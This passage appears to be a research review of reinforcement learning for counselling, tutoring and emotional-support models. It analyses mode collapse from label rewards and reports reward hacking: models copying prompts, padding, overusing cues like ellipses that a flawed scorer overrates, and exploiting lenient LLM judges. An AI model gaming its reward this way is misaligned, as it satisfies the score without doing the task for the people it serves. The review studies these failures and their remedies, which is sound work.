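The fault is in the list of labels, which leaves out most of what makes an abstract useful. The eight labels are all defensible, so a more accurate scorer would not have prevented the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of fault separately from scoring errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, using a list of criteria for each question. In the runs with a strong scorer, the scorer agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria.

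When the panel of three models applied the criteria, it preferred the answers of the model trained on medical questions on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

About 90% of the weight in these lists went to criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Hu's abstracts became shorter and Mahmoud's answers became longer, but both models had learned to include what was on the list. Lists of counselling and tutoring strategies also consist mostly of things to do, and none has a label for leaving out what the person doesn't need.

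A label-match reward can also have this kind of loophole. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) describes a model that names emotions in its own words and earns a reward when they match the annotated ones. The model began listing many emotion words, because each one was another chance of a match and the reward didn't penalise synonyms. The Levenshtein ratio and Jaccard similarity discussed earlier don't have this loophole, since extra labels lower both scores.

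### Copying the prompt

Reinforcement learning can also produce the mechanical imitation it was meant to correct. *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (Naduvilakandy, Jang and Al Hasan, 2026) trains a small Llama model to play patients with substance-use disorders so that new counsellors can practise. The model receives a patient's history, a counsellor's question and a labelled piece of the patient's psychology, such as a core belief or a coping strategy, and should answer in a way that expresses the labelled content.

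The main reward doesn't read the answer. It measures the model's attention, which is a set of weights for how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. If $s_F$ is the share of attention on the labelled content and $s_Q$ the share on the question, the reward is

$$R = 0.9\big[\,0.6\,s_F + 0.4\,s_Q + 0.6\,s_F^{0.6}s_Q^{0.4} + \text{density bonus}\,\big].$$

The third term rewards attention to both passages at once. The density bonus rewards more attention per token to the passages than to the rest of the prompt. A separate, much smaller reward favours longer answers. It is lowest for answers of up to 30 words and highest for answers of 130 words or more.

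The researchers then trained versions with only one part of the reward. The table shows how much the answers overlapped with the prompt, measured with ROUGE-1, which compares single words.

| Reward | Overlap with labelled content | Overlap with question | Answers over 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 0.056 | 0.093 | 100% |
| Attention to labelled content only | 0.532 | 0.028 | 1.6% |
| Attention to question only | 0.023 | 0.647 | 5.3% |
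| Length only | 0.047 | 0.081 | 100% |

The two attention-only models had high overlap scores, and when the researchers read the outputs, they found that many closely followed or directly copied the prompt. A model has to attend to a passage to repeat it, so repetition is a simple way to earn the reward. A counsellor practising with one of these models would hear the patient recite an entry from the case file or repeat the question back.

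Naduvilakandy and colleagues conclude that the combined reward solves the problem, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The length-only model has nearly the same overlap as the full one, so the attention reward may have added little to the length term.

Low overlap in a long answer is also weak evidence against copying. When ROUGE is used to compare an answer with a label, the score is usually the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that come from the label and the share of the label's words that appear in the answer. If a 100-word answer contains a ten-word label in full and uses none of the label's words elsewhere, these shares are 0.1 and 1, and the score is only 0.18.

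### Cues that a learned scorer overrates

Many rewards come from a classifier trained on human annotations, and Pang and colleagues show that a policy can exploit even a small error in such a classifier. They used Sudoku, a number puzzle, because a program can check every answer exactly. They trained the classifier on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid, but deliberately included 500 invalid grids among those labelled valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did.

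The classifier was 99.3% accurate on new grids from the same source, but it also accepted all 1,000 randomly chosen invalid grids that ended in 7. When the researchers used it as a reward, the share of the policy's grids ending in 7 rose to about 85%. The average reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A model trained only to imitate the same examples labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

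High accuracy did not prevent reward hacking because it was measured on the annotated data, where the planted pattern made up 0.05% of examples. A policy generates its own text during training, so it can make a rare pattern common. A classifier of tutoring strategies could therefore agree with annotators on 99% of turns and still be a poor reward.

Models can also exploit cues that nobody planted. In a Chinese-to-English translation task, the reward came from a scorer trained on experts' error annotations, and the experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free. By the end of training, more than three-quarters of the policy's translations contained an ellipsis. Its translations also matched human translations less well than those of a model trained by imitation. In another run, the policy overused "conduct", which annotators had also rarely marked as wrong, and wrote that countries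 "have been able to conduct the evidence" about a virus.

A scorer can also fail on text unlike its training data. One scorer, which judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources, was trained on summaries of at least seven tokens. More than 90% of the trained policy's summaries had at most two tokens. A summary that short can't contradict much of its source.

#### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads more flexibly than a small classifier, but it also makes errors. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge since the previous check that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

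In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them. Intervention labels often have several parts too. In TACT, for example, a hint gives a clue and leaves the learner to revise. A judge that checks only for the clue would accept "Look at your verb: it should be 'went'", even though it gives the correction.

In emotional support, a model may earn the reward with generic warmth. For the benchmark *HEART* (2026), people and LLM judges compared pairs of supportive replies. They agreed on 78.7% of pairs overall, but on only 61.3% of ambiguous ones. Where they disagreed, the LLM judges tended to prefer warm replies that could fit any conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way." *HEART* didn't train a model on these judgements, but training on them would tend to reward such replies. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports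 severe reward hacking in empathetic dialogue when the reward model gave each reply a single score.

### Remedies and their costs

Several of these cases occurred despite a KL penalty, the standard precaution. Hu and colleagues started with a coefficient of 0.2, and the translation models that learned to write ellipses were trained with 0.1.

The arithmetic shows why a penalty may not be enough. If training fully maximises the reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the resulting policy is

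$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose one reply in a thousand contains a cue that raises the reward by 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of writing the cue grow by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000, and it ends up in three-quarters of replies. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is about 55, and the cue ends up in 5% of replies. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the trade-off remains, because the penalty limits a rare but excellent hint just as much as a trick that earns the same reward.

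#### Anchoring to supervised data

Hu and colleagues' remedy keeps some supervised fine-tuning going during reinforcement learning:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \gamma L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

For abstracts, $\gamma$ falls from 2 to 0.5 over training, so the anchor is strongest at the start. Reusing the private abstracts would have weakened the privacy guarantee. Before reinforcement learning, the generator therefore wrote nine abstracts for each set of labels, and the researchers kept the one that matched best.

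The anchored model matched about as many labels as the one trained on the reward alone, and its texts still resembled real abstracts. Supervised training on the selected abstracts without reinforcement learning gave less control, as did anchoring the model to unselected abstracts.

The method took about 24 hours of training on eight A100 processors, plus six or seven hours to write and score the anchor texts. The Gemini model that supplied the reward also selected the anchor texts and measured the final control, so the gain in control has no independent check. For a counselling or tutoring model, using human replies as the anchor would be simpler, but it would also pull the model back towards the wording of its training samples.

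#### Noise and coarser rewards

Another approach is to make the reward less precise, so that small quirks of the scorer matter less. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) trains GPT-2 to write with a requested sentiment. Each token's reward depends on how much the token changes a classifier's estimate that the text has that sentiment. The method sorts these rewards into a few intervals and adds random noise within each one. The noise hides small differences in the classifier's scores, while the policy can still learn from large ones.

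Both control and the variety of the text declined during training without this step. Adding it slowed learning at first, but control ended up higher. When the researchers added noise without the intervals, the results depended heavily on the amount of noise.

Noise is unlikely to hide a cue with a large effect, though, because a token that lifts the reward from the bottom interval to the top keeps nearly all of its advantage. One of the paper's samples, meant to be a positive review of a Mexican restaurant, mentions burritos twice and includes the phrase "a burrito you have to be glad it goes!!!" The sample has the right topic and mood but makes little sense. Li and colleagues warn that models may still learn shortcuts when a scorer is too simple.

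*Echo-N1* found that replacing continuous scores with a pass or fail reduced reward hacking, as did comparing replies with a reference answer. A pass-or-fail reward also removes small differences between replies, but it provides less training signal, because GRPO gets none from a group in which every reply passes.

#### Length and format terms

These terms are easy to add and work well against known loopholes. *AffectGPT-R1* multiplies the reward by a penalty when the model lists too many emotions. In one version, if the reference has $m$ labels and the model lists $n > m$, the multiplier is $1/(n - m + 1)$. Listing five emotions when the reference has two therefore cuts the reward to a quarter.

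However, a model can also exploit a length term. The patient simulator's length reward never falls again after 130 words, so padding beyond that point loses no reward. A minimum length would have ruled out Hu's one-sentence abstract, but the generator might then have written the same sentence followed by filler. A required format has the same weakness, because a model can fill every required part with uninformative text.

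#### Better judges, or a changing list of criteria

A stronger judge helped Mahmoud's models considerably. In medicine, it reduced the drop in overall quality after training from 2.26 points to 0.95. But the gap in the criteria remained, and good judges are expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the price of their stronger judge at 20 times that of their training judge.

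Adding more judges helps less if they share the same preferences. Given how often each judge in *HEART* agrees with people, any two would agree on about two-thirds of pairs if their errors were unrelated. They actually agreed on 85.9%. Some of this gap arises because the human raters disagreed among themselves, but a vote among these judges could easily fail to remove a preference for generic warmth.

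*Rubric Dropout* proposes ignoring a random subset of the criteria at each training step, which needs no extra calls to the judge. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing whenever that criterion is left out. All replies to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

In its experiments with science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak under ordinary training and 16.4 points when the researchers dropped about half of the criteria, so the method slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In a test with medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none. The method could work with a reward that has many parts, such as TherapyGym's nine therapy skills, but not with a reward for a single label, which has only one part. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair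 faulty criteria before training begins.

### Tests that separate behaviour from score

The most common test is to use a scorer that played no part in training. This is most useful when researchers run it throughout training. On an outside medical benchmark, Mahmoud's model with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. An independent scorer would have shown when to stop. However, the scorer becomes less independent if researchers repeatedly use it to choose between models.

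*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports gains under three independent LLM judges, although such judges can share errors.

Having people label replies blind, as suggested earlier for label-match rewards, tests the behaviour more directly. Naduvilakandy and colleagues instead had three domain experts label the patients' psychology to provide reference labels, and five computer-science students check an LLM judge's assessment of the model's answers. The students reviewed 51 pairs, each containing a label and the sentence the judge had matched to it, and the majority accepted 47. This doesn't show that the answers sounded like a patient, because a sentence copied from the label would also be a correct match.

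Changing the requested label in the same conversation, also suggested earlier, can give a measure of how much the label matters. For the cinema sentence and many others like it, researchers could ask the same model once for a hint and once for a correction, and calculate

$$\Delta = P(\text{people label it a hint} \mid \text{hint requested}) - P(\text{people label it a hint} \mid \text{correction requested}).$$

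A model that follows the label has a $\Delta$ close to 1. If it writes "Look at your verb: it should be 'went'" in both cases, $\Delta$ is zero, even if a lenient judge accepts the reply as both a hint and a correction.

Overlap between a reply and its prompt or the training data can reveal copying, but it has to be compared with a baseline, such as the reply's overlap with prompts from other conversations, just as the similarity scores discussed earlier do.

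The table shows which of these tests the studies report for their trained models.

| Study | Scorer not used in training | Blind human labelling | Changed label, same context | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Text quality only, not the labels | No | No | No |
| Naduvilakandy and colleagues | Yes, an LLM judge | No | No | With the prompt |
| Pang and colleagues | Yes, including exact Sudoku rules | No | No | No |
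| Li and colleagues | Yes, a separate classifier | Ratings by five students | Partly | With the training data |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Yes, three LLM judges | No | No | No |

Li and colleagues come closest to running all four. They steered the same neutral openings towards both positive and negative sentiment, and a separate classifier found the right sentiment in 97% and 98% of the results. But their reward targets one sentiment at a time, so this doesn't show that a single model changes its behaviour when the label changes. On their measure of how much the outputs cover the training texts, the reinforcement-learning model scored 2.61 and a model tuned directly on those texts scored 63.08, so in this case reinforcement learning went with far less copying.

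The five students rated how well each text matched the target sentiment, on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, they gave this model 8.2 and an earlier reinforcement-learning method 8.0. The paper doesn't say whether they knew which model had written each text. Blind ratings exist for TherapyGym's therapist and TACTutor, but they measure overall skill, not whether a reply carries out a particular label.

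The patient simulator would have suited a test that changes only the label. It has 17 kinds of label for each patient, but each comes with its own question from the counsellor, so the label and the question always change together. Asking the same question with different labels would separate their effects. TACTutor receives no label, so researchers would have to change the conversation instead, for example by adding two failed hints, and check whether the tutor then gives the answer.

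## Can label rewards make replies more repetitive?

Label rewards can make replies more repetitive. When a context allows several good strategies but the reward is for matching one gold label, a model earns the highest average reward by always picking the most common label. Published experiments show weaker and more mixed effects than the mathematics predicts, partly because training usually stops long before a model reaches that point.

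If a learner writes "Yesterday I go to the cinema", a tutor could sensibly reply with a hint, an error flag or a correction. If the tutor always hints, each hint might be defensible on its own, but a learner who gets ten in a row may well lose patience.

### How far annotators agree

The share of turns on which two annotators agree can look impressive for dull reasons. If both label 90% of turns "question" and the rest "hint", they will agree on 82% of turns even if they assign the labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

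$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The TACT annotators' 76% agreement and kappa of 0.71 imply that they would have agreed about 17% of the time by chance.

Experienced clinicians don't do much better. For *Move by Move*, five licensed psychologists, each with more than six years of independent practice, labelled 868 therapist turns from 19 real or demonstration sessions. They chose from ten "moves", such as inquiry and challenge, and could assign more than one to a turn. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, that gives partial credit when two sets of labels overlap. Alpha averaged 0.63 across the ten pairs of psychologists, and no pair scored above 0.66.

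Agreement also varied between moves, from 0.71 for inquiry and 0.65 for shared understanding (reflecting or validating what the client said) to 0.34 for challenge and 0.19 for supporting change. Rare labels tend to lower the coefficient, which explains some of the difference. Even so, a reward for matching one psychologist's "support change" labels would be very noisy.

GRPO can't average out label noise by sampling more replies, because every reply in a group is compared with the same gold label. If the annotator mislabelled the turn, sampling 64 replies will give a more precise estimate of the wrong update. More annotators, or more contexts of the same kind, would help.

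These figures measure agreement about what a therapist has already said. People probably agree less about what to say next. The SER dataset of emotional-support chats allows for this by having annotators mark a proposed strategy as right or wrong for its context, so several strategies can be right. They also compare pairs of replies and can call both good. In a related evaluation, three trained annotators compared models' replies in 200 chats. Their Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to more than two people, was 0.65.

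### What an exact-match reward favours

Suppose that in a certain kind of context, experts choose a hint with probability 0.5, an error flag with probability 0.3 and a correction with probability 0.2. Nothing in the model's input predicts which one a particular expert will choose. Let $p_s$ be the experts' probability of choosing strategy $s$, and let $q_s$ be the policy's.

A model that minimised its average SFT loss, here $-\sum_s p_s \log q_s$, would copy these proportions and so hint half the time.

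An exact-match reward gives 1 when the policy's strategy agrees with the recorded one. The chance of this is $p_s$ when the policy chooses $s$, so the average reward is

$$J(q) = \sum_s q_s\,p_s.$$

Copying the experts' proportions earns 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, while always hinting earns 0.5. The formula is linear in $q$, so moving one percentage point of probability from error flags to hints adds 0.002 however often the policy already hints, and the best policy always hints.

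The KL penalty opposes this. With the SFT model as the reference, $p_s$ is both the reference probability and the average reward of strategy $s$, so the formula given earlier for the optimum under a penalty becomes

$$q_s \propto p_s\,e^{p_s/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the three terms are $0.5e^5 = 74.2$, $0.3e^3 = 6.0$ and $0.2e^2 = 1.5$. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

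| KL coefficient | Hint | Error flag | Correction | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before reinforcement learning | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 56% | 27% | 17% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 0.48 |
| 0.04 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.50 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

The coefficient of 0.04 comes from *DeepSeekMath*, and most of the dialogue experiments use smaller ones. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps an option's probability above zero if the reference model gives that option some probability. The corrections in the table meet this condition, but a learner would need thousands of lessons' worth of such contexts to see many of them.

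A stronger KL penalty also lowers the average reward here. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical study of planning tasks, finds that output diversity keeps declining without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers accuracy on the training data. The penalty is most useful when the reference model is already good.

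### When the result doesn't hold

The calculation assumes that the model can't predict the expert's choice from the context. If experts give advanced learners hints and correct beginners, a label reward will teach a model that can tell the learners apart to use each strategy with the right group. The reward removes variety only where the model can't predict which strategy the expert would choose. Some of that variety may be arbitrary, but some will reflect reasons that aren't in the transcript.

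It also assumes that training reaches the optimum, and that the reward and penalty have their standard forms. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO doesn't have the exponential optimum above. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, and its penalty has a different gradient from the usual KL penalty. They suggest that with a typical coefficient such as 0.04, the result may still mostly reflect the reward.

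The scaling can be worked out for this example. When the gold label is $s$, the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is $\sqrt{q_s(1-q_s)}$. Dividing by it changes what GRPO maximises, without a penalty, from $\sum_s p_s q_s$ to

$$\sum_s 2p_s \arcsin\sqrt{q_s}.$$

This scaling gives extra weight to rare strategies, because the few replies that match a rare label receive large advantages. If the experts hint 50% of the time and use the other two strategies 30% and 20% of the time, the best policy still always hints. If the split is 40%, 30% and 30%, the best policy hints 80% of the time and uses each of the other strategies 10% of the time. The scaling can therefore keep the policy from always hinting when the experts are closely divided, but the policy still hints twice as often as they do.

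*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is itself the cause of collapse, and that KL penalties only counteract it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, so that common outcomes receive less reward.

In the tutoring example, a hint receives an average reward of $p_s/q_s$ instead of $p_s$. If each update treats the divisor $q_s$ as a fixed number, training maximises $\sum_s p_s \log q_s$, which is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, and so restores the experts' proportions. With a reward that checks only the label, dividing by $q_s$ therefore gives the same result as SFT. It would be more useful with a reward that also scores how well the reply carries out the strategy.

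### Partial credit and sets of acceptable labels

Partial credit gives some wrong answers part of the reward. Suppose an error flag earns 0.5 when the gold label is "correction", and a correction earns 0.5 when the gold label is "error flag". Hints still earn 0.5 on average, but error flags now earn 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and corrections 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum becomes 76% hints, 17% error flags and 7% corrections.

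This keeps more variety, but the reward is still linear, so without a penalty the policy would only give hints. Partial credit can also change which strategy gets the highest reward. If the experts' probabilities were 0.4 for hints and 0.3 each for error flags and corrections, error flags and corrections would each earn 0.45, and hints only 0.4. Whoever decides how much credit to give related labels is therefore also deciding how the model teaches.

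If the reward is instead 1 for any strategy in an acceptable set, and all three strategies are acceptable, they earn the same reward. Only the KL penalty then affects their proportions, so the optimum is the SFT model's 50%, 30% and 20%. If the SFT model also sometimes ignores the mistake, and ignoring it is unacceptable, the reward makes that less common and keeps the other three in the same proportions to each other.

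Real models may not be able to represent the ideal distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a pass-or-fail reward can still cause collapse in that case when $\beta$ is small, because a small gain in the pass rate can outweigh a large loss of variety.

For example, suppose the SFT tutor mixes its strategies and produces an acceptable reply 98% of the time. Another policy gives only hints, and 99.5% of its replies are acceptable. Because the SFT tutor gives hints half the time, the hint-only policy's penalty is about $\beta \log 2$, or $0.69\beta$. The hint-only policy has the higher total whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.022. The policy can therefore learn to use the strategy it is least likely to get wrong, even though every strategy in the set earns the full reward.

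Researchers also have to find out which labels are acceptable. *Move by Move* had models write the therapist's next turn and checked whether at least one of four attempts matched the human turn. For the same models, the match rate was 55% when the reference contained only moves that at least three psychologists had identified, and 66% when it contained every move that at least one psychologist had identified.

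Even the wider reference lists only the moves psychologists saw in one human reply. It leaves out others that would have suited the client, so it is still too narrow to serve as the set of acceptable moves. But if the set included nearly every move, all the replies in a GRPO group would earn the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them.

### Did rewarded models use fewer strategies?

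The results from Zhu and colleagues seem at first to contradict the prediction. The table shows how often their emotional-support models used two or more strategies in one turn. Human supporters did so in 18.9% of the same test turns.

| | All-in-One | One-by-One |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| SFT with written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 8.4% | 7.7% |

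The SFT models' low shares show that a common pattern can displace a rare one even without a reward. Most training turns have a single strategy, and a model that usually picks the most likely option will rarely add another. Reinforcement learning moved both models closer to the human share, but neither reached half of it.

For All-in-One, the choice of data may explain much of the rise. Removing single-strategy examples, as mentioned earlier, cut its training set from 10,679 turns to 3,696. The full set has 1,842 turns with several strategies. If all of these stayed in, their share rose from 17% to about 50%.

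Suppose the human supporter always reassures the person and, with probability $m$, also asks a question. Because of how the reward compares lists, naming only reassurance earns $1 - m/2$ on average, and naming both strategies earns $(1 + m)/2$. Naming both therefore earns more only if $m$ is above 0.5. Removing single-strategy examples raises the apparent value of $m$, which puts it above 0.5 in more contexts.

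One-by-One kept all of its training examples, so its rise must have another cause. Its exact matches on turns with several strategies also increased, as described earlier, so it probably became better at recognising when a supporter would do more than one thing. The calculation predicts no loss of variety in that case, because the context gives some information about the right choice.

The share of turns that use several strategies is also a poor measure of repetition. A model that answered every message with reassurance and then a question would score 100% and still be repetitive. The researchers would need to count how often each strategy and each combination appears before and after training.

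Neither model had much time to collapse. With batches of 1,024 examples and seven passes through the data, All-in-One received about 25 updates and One-by-One fewer than 90. Their KL coefficient of 0.01 would allow an almost total collapse in the tutoring example if training continued to the optimum. In All-in-One's learning curve, the share of turns with several strategies dips for the first four updates and then climbs. One would expect a slight early drop if the model first learned that naming one strategy is usually safe, but this dip is small enough to be noise.

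Other results covered earlier are mixed. In *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, GRPO increased the bias towards certain strategies, as the calculation predicts. In *MIThinker*, where the label contributed little to the reward, reinforcement learning made overused strategies less common.

### A reward for reasoning and replies

PEER, an emotional-support system from August 2025 (since revised), gives clearer evidence of lost variety. Before each reply, the model analyses the conversation, infers the person's emotional state from the text and a photo of their face, and chooses a strategy. The developers trained a reward model on SER's right-or-wrong marks for these steps and its preferences between replies, then used the reward model to score both the steps and the reply during GRPO.

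Scoring steps and replies together is meant to catch mismatches, such as a plan to comfort someone followed by a list of practical suggestions. When the developers used a separate reward model for each, GPT-4o found more cases in which the two scores were inconsistent.

To reduce repetition, PEER's developers used a language model to rewrite training conversations in different personal styles. The model rated each speaker's style on traits such as dominance and steadiness, then rephrased the conversation sentence by sentence while keeping its meaning. The developers also reduced the weight of rewards for redundant replies during GRPO.

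The table shows an early comparison of four versions, all based on a 7-billion-parameter model. The scores for diversity and empathy come from conversations with simulated help-seekers, and each score is the average of ratings from GPT-4o and a specialised scorer. The last column comes from a separate benchmark and gives the simulated person's emotional state at the end.

| | Diversity | Empathy | Final emotional state |
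|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.0 | 75.5 | 19.1 |
| GRPO, separate reward models | 63.1 | 81.5 | 29.9 |
| GRPO, one reward model | 64.9 | 87.0 | 36.2 |
| GRPO, one reward model, redundant replies down-weighted | 76.9 | 88.2 | 48.9 |

Reinforcement learning lowered diversity by 11 to 13 points while improving every other score in the table. This decline is as large as the gain in empathy from SFT to GRPO with one reward model, though the developers called it slight. Down-weighting redundant replies recovered all of the lost diversity and improved the other scores further, so there is no sign here that replies must be less varied to be supportive.

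The early account attributed this recovery to the personality-based rewriting, while the revised one attributes it to the down-weighting. The down-weighting is the more likely explanation because it is the only stated difference between the last two versions. Rewriting in different styles also can't do much to widen a narrow choice of strategies, because it changes how a supporter gives reassurance but not whether they give it.

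PEER's reward doesn't require a match with one gold label, so the exact-match calculation isn't the direct cause of its lost diversity. But the same incentive arises with any reward model that scores one kind of reply above equally useful ones. If it gives gentle reassurance 0.8 and an equally useful question 0.7, always choosing reassurance maximises the average score.

Some repetition is useful, though. A penalty for redundancy could discourage a model from repeating a crisis line's number to someone who needs it again. The revised PEER pointed people to outside help in 30.8% of its replies to 104 messages disclosing a crisis, compared with 40.4% for its SFT version, but this difference could be due to chance.

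### Rewarding a change of tactics

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, measured how often human supporters and chatbots repeat a tactic from one turn to the next, and then trained models to repeat tactics less. They used ten tactics, including validation, advice and questioning. The probability that a tactic in one turn appeared again in the next was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for three older chatbots. BERTScore, which compares meanings, was almost the same for the humans and the chatbots.

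Their reward adds a novelty term to a score for the quality of the reply. If $Q_t$ is the distribution of tactics across the sentences of the new reply and $P_{t-1}$ is the distribution in the previous turn, the novelty term is

$$D = \min\left(\sum_{k=1}^{10} Q_t(k)\log\frac{Q_t(k)}{P_{t-1}(k)},\; 5\right).$$

Each distribution gives a small probability to unused tactics to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the last turn had two sentences of validation and one of advice. A reply with the same mixture scores 0, and a reply with three questions scores about 2.5. The term rewards any change, so the quality score has to discourage unsuitable ones.

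Zhan and colleagues also tried a reward term for using many tactics in one reply. The table shows their results with Qwen3-4B. The "by chance" column is the number of tactics per reply divided by ten, which is roughly the repeat rate expected if the model used all ten tactics equally often and ignored the previous turn.

| | Tactics per reply | Repeat rate | By chance | Empathy, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
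| Human supporters | 1.97 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 2.90 |
| Before training | 4.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 3.75 |
| Quality reward | 6.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 4.62 |
| Quality and novelty | 4.67 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 4.67 |
| Quality and many tactics | 8.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 3.49 |

Training for quality alone raised the repeat rate from 0.57 to 0.67. But the replies also grew from 75 words to 205 and used more tactics, which made some repetition almost unavoidable. The new rate is about what chance would produce, which suggests that the model was writing longer replies, not relying more on particular tactics.

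After training with the novelty term, the model used as many tactics per reply as before but repeated them less often than chance would predict. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the repeat rate was 0.51 both before training and after training with the novelty term, although the trained model used slightly more tactics per reply.

When rewarded for using many tactics within a reply, the model used nearly all ten almost every time, and its score for talking about itself worsened from 1.08 to 4.23 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Sharing one's own reaction is a supportive tactic, so the model could increase its reward by adding it whether or not the person wanted to hear it. A model can exploit a reward for variety much as it can exploit a reward for matching a list of labels.

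The same classifier identified tactics for the reward and measured the repeat rates, so the improvement in variety has no independent check. A separate language model rated empathy, but it gave the human supporters, who averaged 21 words a turn, a much lower score than the trained models, so its scores may simply favour longer replies. The models were also tested only on continuing conversations in which a human had written all the earlier supporter turns, so the tests don't show whether the models would keep changing tactics over a whole conversation.

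## Is it better to reward the label or the effect on the person?

Rewarding the effect looks better in mathematics tutoring, where a program can check within minutes whether a student solves a new problem. But the tutor gives away far more answers unless the reward also includes a rule against this. The case for rewarding the effect is weaker in counselling, because the effects that matter take weeks to appear and the "clients" in training are language models. Nobody seems to have trained one model on labels and another on outcomes, then compared how well they work with real learners or clients.

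Labels have practical advantages. They allow feedback on every turn, whereas a student's final score doesn't show which of ten replies caused the trouble. A supervisor can also look at a label and disagree with it. A reward based on recorded conversations needs no simulated person.

The argument for rewarding the effect is that a strategy can match the label and still not help the person. Suppose a learner writes "Yesterday I go to the cinema" because they have never seen the word "went". The hint "Look at your verb" may match the gold label but leave them stuck. A reward based on what the learner writes next would be low in that case. It would be high for any strategy that worked, so it wouldn't push the model towards the most common label.

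### Do labelled skills predict results among people?

A label reward makes most sense if the labelled skills help people, but the evidence from human counselling is thin and partly contradictory.

*Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome* (Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) used a program to transcribe and label 2,974 sessions between 610 clients and 48 therapists at a university counselling centre. Clients reported their symptoms in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 4, and the average score fell from 1.88 at intake to 1.26 at the last session.

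Therapists who used more reflections or open questions than their colleagues had clients who finished with slightly fewer symptoms, after adjustment for symptoms at intake. The difference was roughly 0.07 points for each standard deviation in the use of reflections. Among clients of the same therapist, those who heard more reflections did no better than the others. The program's empathy ratings didn't predict improvement in either comparison.

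This is a correlational study, so therapists who reflect more may be better therapists in other ways. The lack of a correlation among clients of the same therapist doesn't prove that reflections are useless, either. If therapists give each client about as many reflections as that client needs, the number will barely predict who improves. The program also got about 30% of words wrong in its transcripts, and its agreement with human coders on reflections was only moderate (an F1 score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect).

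In *Beyond Reflection*, Inaba (2026) found a stronger association with a different skill, affirmation, which here means praising the client's strengths or efforts. The study used 6,589 hour-long text sessions in Japanese from *KokoroChat* (2025), in which trained counsellors and trainees played both counsellor and client. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each counsellor message with one of 11 strategies and rated the client's distress from 0 to 3. Affirmation made up 9.9% of counsellor messages in the third of sessions that clients rated highest and 6.5% in the third they rated lowest.

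The table compares the two studies. A negative number means that more of the skill was associated with less distress. The coefficients are of different kinds, so only their signs and rough sizes are comparable.

| Skill | Symptoms after treatment (between therapists) | Change in distress within a session |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | −0.09 | +0.02 |
| Open questions | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Closed questions | Not studied | +0.13 |
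| Suggestions | Not studied | −0.13 |
| Affirmation | Not studied | −0.20 |

Label rewards based on one study would encourage open questions, while those based on the other would discourage them. The studies differ in language, medium and how long they followed each client, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

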